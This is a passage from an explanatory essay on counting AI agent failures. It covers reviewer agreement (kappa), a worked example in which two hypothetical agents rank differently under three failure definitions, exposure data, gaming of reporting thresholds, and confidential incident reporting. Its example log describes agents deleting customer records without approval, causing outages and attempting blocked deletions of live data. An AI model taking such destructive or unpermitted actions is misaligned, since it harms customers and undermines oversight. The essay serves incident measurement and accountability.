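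The auditors' judgment also needs checking. In blind double coding, two auditors label the same runs without seeing each other's labels or the detector's. They report their agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance.

Zhang and colleagues had two reviewers label 80 of the ordering agent's conversations in this way. The reviewers agreed on 72, or 90%. But defects were rare, so chance alone would have produced 74% agreement, and kappa was only 0.61. One reviewer found 15 defects and the other found nine, with eight in common. In seven of the eight disagreements, one reviewer had missed a real defect. Either reviewer working alone would probably have underestimated the defect rate.

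A high kappa shows that reviewers apply a rule consistently, even if the rule is bad. If a company tells both reviewers that an action a human approved never counts as the agent's failure, they may agree perfectly while leaving out most of the harm.

### One log under three definitions

Suppose a company runs two agents, A and B, for 10,000 runs each, and its log contains 20 events. Three people propose definitions of an agent failure:

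- **Strict:** a customer permanently lost data, and no person had approved the action.
- **Middle:** a customer lost data, money or access to the service, even temporarily, whoever approved the action.
- **Loose:** the agent did or attempted something it shouldn't have, including harm inside the company and near misses.

| What the agent did | A | B | Strict | Middle | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
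| Permanently deleted a customer's records without approval | 2 | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Permanently deleted a customer's records after an engineer clicked "approve" | 0 | 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Took a customer's service down until engineers restored it | 1 | 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Overcharged a customer, who got a refund the next day | 0 | 1 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Broke an internal tool | 4 | 1 | No | No | Yes |
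| Tried to delete live data, but a permission check blocked it | 5 | 0 | No | No | Yes |

The ranking doesn't survive. B looks safer under the strict definition, A under the middle one, and B again under the loose one:

| Definition | A, failures per 10,000 runs | B, failures per 10,000 runs | B, if it had made 25,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 2 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Middle | 3 | 7 | 2.8 |
| Loose | 12 | 8 | 3.2 |

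Twenty events are too few to rank the agents with any confidence. If two equally safe agents have ten failures between them, a split at least as uneven as seven to three happens about a third of the time. With ten times as many events in the same proportions, chance would be a poor explanation for either the middle or the loose ranking, but the two would still contradict each other.

The middle definition is the best of the three for a customer choosing between these agents, because it counts the harm customers suffer. The strict definition leaves out two of B's deletions because a busy engineer clicked a button. The loose definition is more useful to a company that plans to run the same agents without the permission check, because it counts A's five attempts to delete live data.

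The last column shows that exposure can matter as much as the definition. If B had made 25,000 runs instead of 10,000, it would have the lower rate under all three definitions, though only by a small margin under the middle one. The dispute over definitions would then matter little to the comparison, but nobody could know that without the number of runs.

### Better records and shared definitions

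The simplest improvement is to record harm in natural units, such as minutes, money and records lost, before ranking it. Suppose the log shows that A's two deletions destroyed 40 records and its outage lasted 12 minutes, while B's three deletions destroyed 9,000 records and its outages lasted five hours in total. Most customers would then prefer A, whatever the strict definition implies. An insurer could also apply its own threshold to the same log. Some harms, such as a stranger reading a customer's private messages, have no natural unit, so the log would still need a plain description of each event.

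Shared definitions would make it easier to compare companies and databases. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025), which recommends ways to standardise incident reports, compares two public collections, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. The AI Incident Database accepts harms and near harms, while AIAAIC accepts "incidents and controversies", and they record different facts about each case.

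Mengesha and colleagues offer a template question that covers both the event and the exposure: among certain subjects with a certain opportunity for harm, how many harmful events happen in a given period? For a coding agent, this might be, "Among runs with permission to delete live customer data, how many deleted data that the customer wanted to keep, per quarter?" Two companies that answer this question have at least tried to count the same events. They may still detect different shares of those events, and no definition can correct that difference.

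Companies can also exploit any fixed definition to avoid reporting harm. Wei and Heim describe American data-breach laws that exempted encrypted data, so companies didn't report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about breaches fell by 13.1%. Companies can exploit vague rules too. When US road-safety rules were unclear about which defect documents carmakers had to hand over, manufacturers denied that problems were related to safety, and one later recalled cars for the same problems the regulator had identified.

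Recording outages in natural units, such as minutes, makes some of this gaming visible. Suppose companies must report outages of ten minutes or more. A regulator should be suspicious if a company's log contains forty outages of nine minutes and two of eleven. The regulator couldn't see this pattern in a log that recorded each outage only as "reportable" or "not reportable".

### Publishing exposure and paying for audits

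Companies should also publish their agents' exposure. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that the federal crash reports for driverless cars can't support fair comparisons without exposure data. Even rough disclosures can help. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) builds its denominators from the mileage milestones Waymo announces.

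Confidentiality is a weak reason for companies to publish nothing about the number of runs, even if the exact figure would reveal how well a product sells. They could round it to one significant figure, which changes the failure rate by at most half, while changing the definition in the example above multiplied B's rate by eight. They could also give the exact figure to an auditor or regulator.

Confidentiality is a much stronger reason not to publish the logs themselves, which can contain customers' code, contracts and private messages. Outside auditors could read the logs in confidence and publish only the counts, their coding rules and their inter-rater agreement (kappa).

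Independent coding is also expensive. If two people each spend 15 minutes on each of 5,000 runs, the audit takes 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work for one person. A leading AI company can easily afford that, but a ten-person firm can't. Trigger tools like those used in hospitals would reduce the reading, and a regulator could require full audits only above a certain number of runs. A language model couldn't replace the human readers entirely, because people would still have to measure how much it misses.

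### Reports that people are afraid to make

Wei and Heim say that the fear of punishment that keeps people from reporting incidents persists even in anonymous systems. An engineer who approved an agent's disastrous command may reasonably doubt that an anonymous report will protect them if only three people had access that night.

NASA's confidential reporting scheme for aviation has received more than two million reports, partly because NASA doesn't regulate airlines. But when the US rail regulator set up a similar scheme, also run by NASA, only 23 of about 800 railroads joined, and some of those left because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would join more readily, because they compete fiercely and already hesitate to share technical information. AI companies also have almost no labour unions, which help to run some of the aviation schemes.

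Giving up on penalties would also have a drawback. Wei and Heim cite a study in which laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by about 10%, possibly because companies became more careful. A sensible compromise is to combine a legal duty to report serious harm to a regulator with a separately run, confidential channel for mistakes and near misses.

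Neither system would produce a trustworthy failure rate, because people would still decide what to report. Random audits and automatic records are better because they rely on logs rather than on engineers' willingness to admit failures. But a company that expects a fine for whatever auditors find has a reason to log less and delete logs sooner, so any rule that requires audits should also specify what companies must log and how long they must keep it.
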